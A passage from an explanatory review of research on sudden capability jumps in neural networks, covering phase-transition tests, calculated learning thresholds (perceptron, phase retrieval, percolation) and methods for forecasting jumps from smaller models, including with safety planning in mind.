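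The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with some help from the format, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting networks trained on sequences of up to 30 and were tested on sequences of 60. At many network sizes, some networks handled the greater length and others mostly failed, with few in between. With the same data and settings, a plot of accuracy against size could show a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seed.

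As the addition networks grew, the most common result switched from failure to success at a certain size. The share of networks that succeeded and the average score of the successful ones both rose much more gradually. A single series of models would therefore show a jump at a size determined partly by chance.

The real threshold for addition was at two attention heads per layer. With one head, no network could handle the longer sums, and with two, a cluster of successful networks suddenly appeared. When the researchers varied depth instead, the same thing happened at three layers. They interpret these thresholds as the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only when they were considerably larger, and those with eight heads, four times the minimum, still split into two pronounced clusters. Counting also required a minimum depth. Single-layer networks counted almost perfectly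 up to the length they were trained on, but all of them failed beyond it, however wide they were.

Counting the successful networks also showed that, over some range, wider networks scored lower on average because fewer of them succeeded, even though those that did kept improving. Someone who trained only one network of each width might have concluded that the ability disappeared with scale.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters. The clusters remained when they instead measured each answer by its highest single-token loss, which changes continuously as the network improves.

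Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the team partly reset existing models instead. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained the models further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. They report 80 restarts per mix, although an appendix gives 20 for the runs that varied the mix for the larger model.

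| Share of multiple-choice data | Result for the 0.5-billion model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most restarts score near zero because they don't answer in the required format |
| 10% | One cluster near zero, another at or above the 25% that guessing would give |
| Over 20% | All 80 restarts at around the guessing level or above |

At 10 per cent, the larger model consistently scored at or above the guessing level. The clusters in the smaller model also appeared in its loss on the test questions, where a statistical test rejected a single cluster (*p* < 0.001), but not in its overall training loss. These restarts shared most of their starting weights and differed mainly in whether they learned to answer in the right format, so they are weaker evidence about independently trained language models than the arithmetic experiments are about small networks.

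The team also trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that has learned English grammar asks "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" One that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb asks "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With three layers, the models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70 per cent. With six, they were all more systematic. Most of the 80 runs scored 100 per cent, and some scored zero because they had learned to move the first auxiliary verb.

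Near such a threshold, a forecast for one training run can only be a probability. Suppose a tenth of runs at a certain size would produce a dangerous ability. A developer who trained five models of that size would still have a 59 per cent chance of finding nothing, so that result reveals little. Ruling out a one-in-ten chance with 95 per cent confidence would take 29 models in a row without the ability. If ten developers each trained one model of that size, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one model had the ability. The first dangerous model could therefore be well below the size at which most models are dangerous, and the minimum capacity would be the safer figure to plan around.

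It is unclear how wide this uncertain range is for large models. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can affect the result as much as choosing new values for all the weights. However, Barez and colleagues describe a comparison by Oskar van der Wal's group in which most capabilities appeared at similar stages of training regardless of the seed, though a few runs differed substantially.

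A small system near a first-order transition would also be expected to produce two clusters, because it may settle into either of two patterns. If the jump in addition ability is such a transition, the range of sizes with mixed outcomes should shrink relative to the threshold as some other quantity grows, perhaps the length of the sums. Zhao and colleagues kept the length fixed, so their results are consistent with a phase transition but do not establish one. Training could also get stuck in a poor solution for reasons unrelated to a critical point.

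### Evidence from inside the model

All the scores so far measure what models do. Krakauer and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot show that a network has entered a new phase. A computer program may do nothing useful until its programmer writes the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that a phase transition. They think a trained network may be more like the program than like water. Water molecules are all alike and organise themselves by simple rules, whereas training adjusts each of a network's weights individually, using information from an enormous body of text.

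They would be more impressed by a reorganisation inside the network that allows a simpler description of how it works. One example involves double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. They do not count double descent itself as evidence, because polynomial curve fitting can produce it too. But they find one result persuasive. In unpublished work on image networks, Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the weights changed from one mathematical form to another where the error peaked.

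Havlík takes nearly the opposite view and considers the debate about scores irrelevant. Havlík argues that neural networks are complex nonlinear systems whose abilities genuinely emerge from the cooperation of many simple parts, as in physics or biology. Even if that is right, it gives little support to the first premise, because weather is also complex and nonlinear, and most changes in the weather have no critical point. Havlík also considers it practically impossible to predict when a network will reach the state in which a new ability appears.

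Examining a model's internals may not quickly settle whether a capability jump is a phase transition. Barez and colleagues report experiments in which many attention heads gradually began to behave like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. A researcher who examined one head at a time would have found nothing abrupt. This isn't evidence against a phase transition, because no single link in a random network changes abruptly at the percolation threshold either. The order parameter has to describe the whole model, and researchers first have to work out what it is.

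### Which jumps pass

| Jump | Control parameter | Order parameter | Does it sharpen in a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying with standard attention | Training sequences relative to text length | Strength of the copying pattern | Yes, by derivation |
| Copying with linear attention | Number of training sequences | Strength of the copying pattern | No, it is a crossover |
| Inferring new word pairs in the artificial language | Share of possible pairs in the training data | Size of the largest cluster of linked words | Yes in the percolation model, which the transformers only resemble |
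| Grokking | Weight decay, in one study | Success on unseen examples | Probably, on finite-size evidence |
| Adding longer numbers, across seeds | Attention heads or layers | Accuracy, with no internal structure identified | Not tested |
| Three-digit addition in GPT-3 | Parameters or training compute | None beyond the score | Not tested |

The jumps that qualify as phase transitions, or come close, occur in small or simplified networks, where researchers know what structure the model has to learn and can change the size of the problem. Some of these simplified networks have proven thresholds. For the jumps in large language models that prompted the argument, the first premise remains a conjecture.

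A jump that fails the strict test may still be predictable. A crossover has no exact critical point, but forecasters can try to locate its midpoint by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results of smaller models.

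## Learning thresholds that have been calculated

For a few simplified problems, theorists have calculated how much data a network needs before it can learn a rule, and in simulations networks became able to learn the rule at close to the calculated amount. These results are the strongest support for the argument's second premise, that researchers can know a critical point before any model reaches it. In every case, though, the researchers had created both the rule and the data.

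### A jump to perfect answers

Around 1990, physicists were studying learning with methods they had developed for disordered magnets. One of their models was the binary perceptron, a network with *N* inputs, *N* weights and one output, where each input and weight is either +1 or −1. It multiplies each input by its weight and outputs the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" of the same design has to work out those weights from the labelled examples. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap *R*, which is 1 when all the student's weights match the teacher's and 0 when half of them do.

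Simple counting puts the threshold between 1 and about 1.45. Picking out one of 2^*N* possible students takes *N* bits, and each label supplies at most one bit, so α must be at least 1. The upper limit comes from counting the wrong students that fit every example. A student with overlap *R* gives the teacher's answer to a random input with probability *q* = 1 − arccos(*R*)/π. Such a student matches a share *f* = (1 + *R*)/2 of the teacher's weights, and there are roughly e^(*Ns*) of them, where *s* = −*f* ln *f* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *f*). After α*N* examples, the expected number that have made no mistake is about e^(*N*(*s* + α ln *q*)). Once α exceeds about 1.45, the exponent is negative for every *R* below 1, and almost certainly no wrong student is left. Students with about 85 per cent of their weights right are the hardest to rule out.

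This count overestimates the threshold because it is an average. With 1,000 weights and 1,300 examples, the expected number of surviving wrong students is well over 10¹⁵, but nearly all of that comes from rare sets of examples that leave enormous numbers of them, while a typical set leaves none. The replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered magnets, corrects for this and puts the threshold at about 1.245. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit all the examples below that value, and only the teacher does above it. The student's error falls as examples accumulate and then drops abruptly to zero. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* compares this to a first-order transition in a solid.

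Even when the examples leave only one possible answer, a student still has to find it. The same 2025 paper lists four algorithms that can solve the problem, at least when α is outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5. The calculated threshold lies inside that window, so it marks the point where the examples contain enough information to determine the answer, but a particular training method may need more examples.

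### One neuron trained by gradient descent

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculate how much data this method needs on a problem called phase retrieval. Each example has an input **x**, which is a list of *d* independent random numbers from a bell curve, and an output *y* = (**θ**·**x**)², where **θ** is a hidden direction in *d*-dimensional space. Because of the square, *y* gives how far the input lies along the hidden direction but not on which side. Similar problems arise in X-ray imaging, where detectors record the strength of a wave but not its phase.

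The control parameter is δ, the number of examples per input dimension. With 1,000 dimensions, δ = 6 means 6,000 examples. The order parameter is the correlation between the learned direction and the hidden one, ignoring sign. In the limit of many dimensions, no method can do better than chance when δ is below 1/2, but an efficient algorithm designed for the problem can do so when δ is above 1/2.

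Montanari and Wang trained a single neuron on the same problem, using a GeLU activation, a smooth response function common in language models. Their theory predicts that learning from random weights requires a δ of about 6.0, twelve times the minimum. They tested this in simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, counting a run as a success if the correlation reached 0.5. The success rate jumped from near zero to near one around δ = 6. For a neuron with a different activation, the theory predicted 3.6, and the simulations again agreed. When the neuron started from the direction produced by the efficient algorithm instead of random weights, it needed only about a fifth as much data.

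### A downhill direction in the curvature

Gradient descent has trouble with phase retrieval because every input **x** has a mirror image −**x** that is equally likely and has the same *y*. The gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the contributions along the hidden direction cancel on average. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the weights are still essentially uncorrelated with the hidden direction when *d* is very large. The training loss falls anyway, because the neuron fits accidental patterns in the training examples.

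Eventually the gradient becomes small, and the neuron's movement depends mainly on how the loss curves around its current position. For a single neuron, the Hessian, a *d*-by-*d* matrix that describes this curvature, is

*H* = (1/*n*) Σ *g*ᵢ **x**ᵢ**x**ᵢᵀ,

where *n* is the number of examples and *g*ᵢ is a number that depends on the *i*-th output and the neuron's current response. The product **x**ᵢ**x**ᵢᵀ stays the same when **x**ᵢ changes sign, so mirror images no longer cancel, and the matrix contains a trace of the hidden direction.

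It also contains random noise, which is stronger when there are fewer examples per dimension. Below the threshold, the noise hides the trace, and the directions in which the loss curves downward most are unrelated to the hidden one. Above the threshold, a single direction separates from the rest. The loss curves downward along this direction, which has a definite correlation with the hidden one, so the neuron can lower the loss by moving along it towards the solution.

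The efficient algorithm also looks for a special direction in a matrix of this form, but its designers chose the *g*ᵢ to make the hidden direction stand out as clearly as possible. In the neuron, the loss and the activation determine the *g*ᵢ, and the resulting values are usually not the best choice. This explains the gap between 1/2 and 6.0. The threshold therefore depends on the whole training procedure, including the step size and the starting weights, as well as on the problem.

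Montanari and Wang had to solve their equations numerically to get the figure of 6.0. The δ at which a downhill direction appears rises during training, from about 4.35 before the first step to 5.85 after ten steps. They extrapolated these values to a limit of about 6.05, much as physicists extrapolate lattice thresholds from small grids.

### Training time near the threshold

Even with enough data, the neuron may learn slowly. In 5,000 dimensions, a random starting direction has a correlation of only about 0.014 with the hidden direction. To reach 0.5, the correlation must grow roughly 35-fold. If it grows by 5 per cent per step, this takes about 73 steps. At 1 per cent it takes about 360 steps, and at 0.1 per cent about 3,600.

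The gain depends on how far the informative direction stands out from the others in the Hessian. As δ falls to the threshold, this gap shrinks to zero, so the training time grows without limit. Montanari and Wang's simulations with 5,000 dimensions show the trend:

| Examples per dimension | Examples in total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | The neuron never finds the direction |
| 10 | 50,000 | It finds the direction after about 300 steps |
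| 15 | 75,000 | It finds the direction after about 100 steps |
| 50 | 250,000 | It learns quickly, and training and test losses stay close |

With 10 or 15 examples per dimension, the neuron groks. Its performance on new examples improves late, when it finds the hidden direction. Someone who stopped the 50,000-example run after 200 steps could easily have concluded that there was too little data.

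Montanari and Wang prove what the Hessian looks like after a fixed number of steps, as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together, including the value of δ at which the informative direction appears. They do not prove that the neuron then follows that direction to the solution. That stage takes a number of steps that grows like ln *d*, which the proof does not cover, so they rely on a heuristic argument that the simulations support. Because ln *d* is only about 8 even for 4,000 dimensions, the two stages are not cleanly separated in practice, and they note that learning may start at a δ somewhat smaller than the theoretical value.

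### A threshold for each feature

Phase retrieval has only one thing to learn. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, study a teacher network with many hidden neurons, about as many as it has inputs. Each hidden neuron responds to one direction in the input, called a feature, and the teacher's output is a weighted sum of their responses. A feature's strength *v* is its weight in that sum. According to their calculation, the best possible student can learn a feature only if

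(*n*/*d*) × *v*² / (Δ + ε) > λ.

Here Δ is the variance of the random noise in the teacher's answers, ε is the student's remaining error, and λ is a constant that depends on the activation function. The formula includes ε because features the student has not yet learned act as extra noise. If the total noise stays the same, a feature half as strong needs four times as much data.

As the amount of data grows, the student therefore learns the features one after another, from the strongest to the weakest, and its knowledge of each starts with a jump. Nguyen and Barbier also analysed a teacher with two hidden layers. In that case, the student learns nothing at first, and then its knowledge of the whole first layer and the strongest features of the second appears in a single jump.

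In the one-layer case, many features with sharp thresholds can together produce a smooth error curve that looks like an ordinary scaling law. If the strength of the *i*-th feature is proportional to 1/*i*, the number of learned features grows roughly as the square root of the number of examples, and the total error falls as one over that square root. Four times as much data then doubles the number of learned features and halves the error. A forecaster would need to know a particular feature's strength to predict when the student will learn it, and that strength cannot be read from the smooth curve. If the estimated strength is off by a factor of two, the predicted data requirement is off by a factor of about four.

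This result is less secure than the one for phase retrieval. The whole derivation is heuristic. Simulations of the ideal student agree with the predicted errors, but Nguyen and Barbier started them with the features predicted to be learnable already in place, so, as they point out, the simulations cannot confirm how many features are learnable. They also trained ordinary networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Networks of about the right size followed the predicted scaling laws, except that the weakest features, roughly 5 per cent of the total, remained unlearned even with a lot of data. The jumps also depend on a restricted class of activation functions. In the single-feature version of the problem, learning has no threshold with ReLU, one of the most widely used activations.

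### Linking words in an artificial language

Lubana and colleagues asked what a network has to infer from its training text, then calculated when the text would contain enough clues. Their artificial language has 900 entities, which act as nouns, and 18,000 properties that can describe them. Both are divided equally among ten classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. An entity can have any property of its own class and none from another, but the training text includes only 15 per cent of the valid pairs. To get the others right, a model has to infer which words belong to the same class.

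A model can infer pairs of words that its training text never states by following links. Suppose the text describes a lawyer as stoic, and a man as both stoic and tall. The shared property connects the lawyer to the man, so "tall" is probably a valid description of the lawyer too. Lubana and colleagues treat entities and properties as two sets of points and link an entity to a property whenever the text pairs them. While the clusters of linked words are small, the model can't infer most new pairs. Once a large cluster forms, it can connect most of the words in a class.

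The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let |*E*| be the number of entities and |*K*| the number of properties, and suppose the text has so far shown each possible pair with probability *p*. Someone who follows a link to a property finds on average about *p*|*E*| further links from it to other entities. Each of those entities leads to about *p*|*K*| further properties. Every round trip therefore multiplies the number of newly reached properties by *p*²|*E*||*K*|. If this factor is below one, the search dies out, and if it is above one, the cluster keeps growing. The threshold is where the factor equals one:

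*p*c = 1/√(|*E*||*K*|).

Since there are |*E*||*K*| possible pairs, the text must have included about √(|*E*||*K*|) of them. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,025 pairs out of 16.2 million. Dividing the words into ten classes does not change the total, because each class needs about 402 pairs.

Lubana and colleagues gave the models fresh sentences at every training step, so the number of different pairs seen should at first grow in proportion to the number of steps. If the number of entities is fixed, the training needed should therefore grow as √|*K*|. For example, raising the number of properties from 18,000 to 72,000 would double the threshold from 4,025 to 8,050 pairs, which should also double the training needed.

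### What the language experiments found

The researchers trained small transformers on versions of the language with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties and measured how often a model gave an entity a valid property. Because there are ten classes, a model that knew only the grammar would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that memorised pairs would raise this to about 15 per cent by the time the improvement began. The models later reached 30 to 35 per cent, which suggests that they were inferring pairs they had never seen.

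As predicted, the points at which this improvement began lined up across the different versions when Lubana and colleagues divided the number of training steps by √|*K*|. The time needed to learn grammar did not change with the number of properties, as expected if only the learning of classes depends on these links.

This is good evidence for the predicted trend, but only over a modest range. The largest number of properties was 2.6 times the smallest, so the theory predicted only about 1.6 times as much training. The researchers did not test the fourfold increase in the example above. The percolation model also assumes that a network can follow chains of any length, whereas a real network might follow only short ones.

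The theory is much less accurate about where the transition occurs. Each training step used 128 sentences, about a quarter of which described a property of an entity. At that rate, 4,025 different pairs would appear within about 130 steps, yet the models began to generalise only after thousands of steps. A pair may have to appear several times before it counts. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four appearances when they estimate what memorisation could achieve. But repeat appearances become rarer as the number of possible pairs grows, so a four-appearance rule would make the required training grow almost in proportion to |*K*|, which does not fit the results. The percolation model can therefore predict how far the transition moves when the language changes, but only if someone has first measured the transition in one version of the language.

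It did not predict when the models would learn to unscramble sentences, a task that uses the same knowledge. The model gets the words of a sentence in random order and has to put them in the right order. For sentences that describe a property, the point where improvement began grew as |*K*|^1.5, not |*K*|^0.5. At that rate, four times as many properties would take eight times as much training. With 1,800 entities instead of 900, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2, while the one for choosing valid properties stayed at 0.5. Lubana and colleagues can't explain this, but they suspect that unscrambling also depends on other things the network has to learn.

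The percolation formula's failure on unscrambling may matter more for safety forecasts than its success. Dangerous abilities such as writing exploits are complex tasks that draw on many kinds of knowledge, so they are probably more like unscrambling than like knowing which words go together. Extrapolating with the formula from a small version of the language would have predicted unscrambling much too early in a larger one. Predicting a dangerous ability too early is safer than predicting it too late, but repeated false alarms could make people ignore a real one.

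### What the calculations need to know

Each of these thresholds is the result of a calculation that started from a precise description of the data, the task and the learner:

| Problem | Data | What there is to learn | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary perceptron | Random inputs of +1 and −1 | A teacher whose weights are +1 or −1 | The best possible student |
| Phase retrieval | Independent inputs from a bell curve | One hidden direction, with a squared output | One neuron with a known loss, activation, step size and start |
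| Wide network | Independent inputs from a bell curve, with a known amount of noise | Many features of known strength | The best possible student |
| Artificial language | Known numbers of entities and properties, paired at random | Which words belong to the same class | Any network that can follow links between words |

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews many more calculations of this kind and describes the models as idealised. Theorists chose these models partly because the equations can be solved, so success with them is weak evidence of how often such calculations would work for problems that nobody designed.

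The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) could fill in the last column. The calculation would still not be easy, since even changing the activation function in a single neuron moved the threshold from 6.0 to 3.6.

The data are harder to describe because nobody has an exact rule for how human writing arises. A developer can only count things in the training text, such as how often two words occur together. Montanari and Wang leave open even the simpler cases where the inputs don't follow a bell curve or vary more in some directions than in others. Developers also train models by trial and error on tasks, so part of the data depends on what the model can already do.

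A forecaster might not need the full rule. The formula for the percolation threshold uses only the numbers of entities and properties, and a more general version allows some words to have many more links than others. If a few such statistics also determined the thresholds for real text, developers could measure them. Nguyen and Barbier mention two regularities that suggest feature strengths might follow a simple pattern. Word frequencies fall off roughly as a power of their rank, and natural images have a similarly regular spectrum. But they note that neither directly measures how important a feature is.

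The largest gap is in knowing what a model has to learn. Lubana and colleagues knew that their models had to discover ten classes because they had put the classes into the language. Nobody has a similar list of what a model must learn before it can turn a software flaw into a working exploit, or knows how strongly each item would affect the model's predictions. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for such structures in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. Even if this worked, it would reveal only the structures behind abilities that a model had already acquired. For an ability that no model has yet shown, researchers would have to work out the structure from the task alone.

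## Predicting a jump from smaller models

Forecasters who cannot work out what a task requires can still train a series of smaller models, plot their scores against size and extend the curve. This method requires no theory of the data or the learner, and it works fairly well for loss, which changes steadily with scale. Jumps are harder to predict this way because the models below a jump all score about the same.

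### What the flat part of a curve can show

Suppose performance follows an S-shaped curve,

*y* = *A*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀))).

Here *x* is a measure of scale, such as the logarithm of training compute, and *k* sets the steepness. The curve levels off at a score of *A*. A forecaster wants to know *x*₀, the midpoint, where the score is half of *A*.

Far below the midpoint, the exponential is much larger than 1, so *y* is close to *A*e^(−*kx*₀) × e^(*kx*). The growth rate of the score gives *k*. The data otherwise determine only the product *A*e^(−*kx*₀), which can be the same for a curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint as for one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint.

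In the following example, both scores at first rise tenfold for every tenfold increase in compute. One curve levels off at 10 per cent, with its midpoint at 10²⁴ operations, and the other at 100 per cent, with its midpoint at 10²⁵.

| Training compute | Low curve, early midpoint | High curve, late midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.0990% | 0.0999% |
| 10²³ | 0.91% | 0.99% |
| 10²⁴ | 5.0% | 9.1% |
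| 10²⁵ | 9.1% | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 9.9% | 91% |

Telling the two scores apart at 10²² operations would take tens of millions of test questions. On a four-option multiple-choice test, even the early rise would be undetectable, because guessing gives 25 per cent, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 questions.

A forecaster who knows the ceiling, *A*, can resolve the ambiguity. If *A* is 100 per cent, the product gives *x*₀. But this assumes that models will eventually get nearly everything right and that the curve keeps the same form all the way up. Data from the flat part cannot confirm either assumption.

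A strict continuous transition has no early rise to measure. In an infinite random network, the largest cluster's share of the points is exactly zero at an average of 0.2 links per point and still zero at 0.9, just below the threshold of one. If a capability depended entirely on such a cluster, every model below the threshold would score zero, and no number of test questions would reveal how far away the threshold was. Finite systems do show a small rise before the threshold, but it shrinks as the systems grow. A sharper transition therefore leaves less to extrapolate from, but it also has a more definite critical point, which a theory might make it possible to calculate, as it does for the random network.

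### Many small jumps in a smooth loss curve

Loss is much easier to extrapolate, but Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give a reason to doubt that it will show signs of coming jumps. They suppose that a model's knowledge is made up of pieces, such as a fact or the ability to continue a number sequence, and that a model learns each piece either completely or not at all. They also suppose that models learn the most useful pieces first.

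Suppose the *k*-th piece helps with a share *p*ₖ of all predictions, where *p*ₖ is proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), and learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from *b* to *a*. After a model has learned the first *n* pieces, the loss it could still remove is (*b* − *a*) times the sum of the remaining *p*ₖ, which is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. If each piece takes the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size *N*, and the removable loss falls as 1/*N*^α. This is an ordinary scaling law, even though each improvement is a jump. Nguyen and Barbier's wide networks produce smooth error curves in a similar way.

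Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure. Each input is a string of bits, some of which select one of 500 subtasks. The network has to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and each subtask uses its own three. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. At these frequencies, the hundredth subtask comes up in about one example in 1,800. Learning it removes less than one per cent of the remaining loss, which is too little to notice in the total.

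The researchers also suggest forecasting a capability by estimating how often it would help a model predict its training text. In their account, a model needs the same number of relevant examples to learn any skill, so a skill that is useful a tenth as often needs ten times as much data. It would also need about 8.4 times as many parameters if α is 0.083, the value they measured for the Pythia language models. The frequency is hard to estimate for a skill such as spotting a memory error in a program, because the skill has no fixed wording to search for.

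The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens on which the loss dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that all learning is discrete, and accept that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also sorted 10,000 predictions of a small Pythia model into groups that seemed to use the same skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

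According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Real loss falls faster during training than the model predicts, so a forecast in training steps would probably place the jump too late.

### Counting very rare successes

A small model that appears unable to solve a problem may still solve it occasionally. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looked for such successes by having models answer each question repeatedly until one or two answers were right, up to about 100,000 attempts. If it takes *K* attempts to get *r* right answers, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. This method detected success rates of around one in 100,000, which rose steadily with model size.

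To extrapolate, they assumed that the loss on each token of a right answer falls towards zero as 1/*N*^α. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then

*P* = e^(−*c*/*N*^α),

where *c* depends on the task. The ceiling is 100 per cent by assumption, which removes the ambiguity between height and midpoint.

The team trained one series of models on program code and another on a mixture of code and general text. They fitted curves to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion:

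| Test | Training data | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | Code | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Mixture | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | Mixture | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | Mixture | 0.311% | 0.261% |

These predictions used a separate curve for each question. A single curve for the whole test was off by 9 to 21 per cent. The paper highlights the result in the first row, but the Emoji Movie prediction was 19 per cent too high.

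The forecasts also went only a little beyond the models used in the fit. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest of these and, since the amount of data grew in proportion, about 2.6 times the training compute. It still failed 94 per cent of the programming attempts, so the forecast covered only the low end of the curve. The single-curve fit for HumanEval, with α = 0.29, extrapolates to a 50 per cent success rate at about 280 billion parameters. If the curve passed through the same point at 2.4 billion parameters, it would reach 50 per cent at about 480 billion with α = 0.26 and at about 180 billion with α = 0.32.

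Some abilities did not follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from a prompt, performance accelerated relative to the formula. On the other three, some of the smallest models had no successes even after 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows.

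An invented example shows how this would affect a forecast. Suppose one mechanism succeeds with probability e^(−5/*N*^0.1) and another with probability e^(−20/*N*^0.5). At *N* = 10, the first succeeds 1.9 per cent of the time and the second only 0.2 per cent. A forecaster who fitted the early data would predict a score of about 8 per cent at *N* = 1,000, where the second mechanism would succeed 53 per cent of the time. The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. Hu and colleagues show that a curve with two mechanisms fits better than a curve with one, but it also has twice as many adjustable numbers, and the data covered only seven model sizes.

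The method works only for tasks where guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice tests. It also needs a quick way to check answers. This requirement is easier to meet for exploits than for many other dangerous abilities, because a program can test whether an exploit works.

### Moving the jump to smaller models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to make the jump appear in existing models by finetuning them, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. They found that finetuned models begin to improve on a task at a higher pretraining loss, and therefore at a smaller scale, than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. With more finetuning examples, the improvement begins at an even smaller scale.

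The researchers describe each score as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a value *E*, and as a rising straight line after that. They then fit a formula for how *E* depends on the number of finetuning examples, *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*.

Setting *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models without finetuning. To test this, the researchers fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved at different stages of training. They compared the prediction with the actual start of the rise, which they found with the help of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. A forecast counted as a success if it was within 0.1 of the true loss.

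| Test | What it asks for | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice answers on academic subjects | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | Solutions to school maths problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Judgements of whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice answers about everyday matters | 1.9 times ahead |

These figures compare the most heavily trained model in the fit with the first model above the jump. The forecasts succeeded on all four tests when all the 3-billion-parameter copies were included. They became unreliable with fewer copies, and on GSM8K one failed forecast lay between two successful ones.

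The margin of 0.1 is also fairly generous. Snell and colleagues estimate that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would have to grow from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters to lower their loss by 0.15. At that scale, an error of 0.1 would correspond to a two- or threefold difference in model size. The difference is smaller for the small OpenLLaMA models, whose loss falls faster as they grow, but 0.1 is still a wide margin for forecasts that reach only two to four times ahead.

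The figure of 325 billion parameters comes from a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of them. The researchers predicted that performance would begin to rise at about 325 billion, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because no LLaMA 2 model is that large.

This method comes closest, of those tested in these years, to what a safety forecaster needs, because it starts from models that cannot yet do the task. However, it needs training examples of the dangerous ability. Snell and colleagues also warn that finetuning on one task may help less when an agent has to combine many skills. For comparison with their method's reach, they note that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of the compute, though only for tasks on which the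 smaller models had already begun to improve.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide opposite trends. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions by difficulty and tested 56 language models on them. They measured the probability each model gave to the correct choice instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

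On the hardest questions, models first got worse as they grew, then improved. One such question is where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models tended to miss the negation and gave the correct choice the lowest probability of the four. On the easiest questions, performance rose, fell and then rose again. Below the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled out. Overall performance began to climb steeply at about the point where performance on the easy questions began its second rise. Wu and Lo found similar patterns on five other tests.

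The forecasting method fits one polynomial to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the jump, then averages the two and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU it predicted the steep rise, while an S-curve fitted to the same models did not. It also did well on tests of arithmetic and Persian. The charts run to about 10²⁴ operations, roughly thirty times the compute at which MMLU scores began to rise steeply, and much further than the other forecasts reached.

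That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because Wu and Lo located the start of the jump by eye on a chart that already included the larger models. A real forecaster would not know which models came last before the jump. Wu and Lo also chose a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy questions after seeing that the curve rises, falls and rises again. Such polynomials can rise or fall sharply just outside the range of their data, so a forecast from slightly smaller models might have looked very different. The opposite trends are a useful discovery about these tests, but the forecast is a reconstruction of a known jump.

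### Thresholds borrowed from other models and tasks

Another approach replaces model size with loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stays at the guessing level until the pretraining loss falls below a certain value, η, whatever the size of the model or the number of training tokens. The required size then follows from a scaling law. If *L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α for a fixed amount of data, the loss reaches η at

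*N* = *N*₀/(η − *L*∞)^(1/α).

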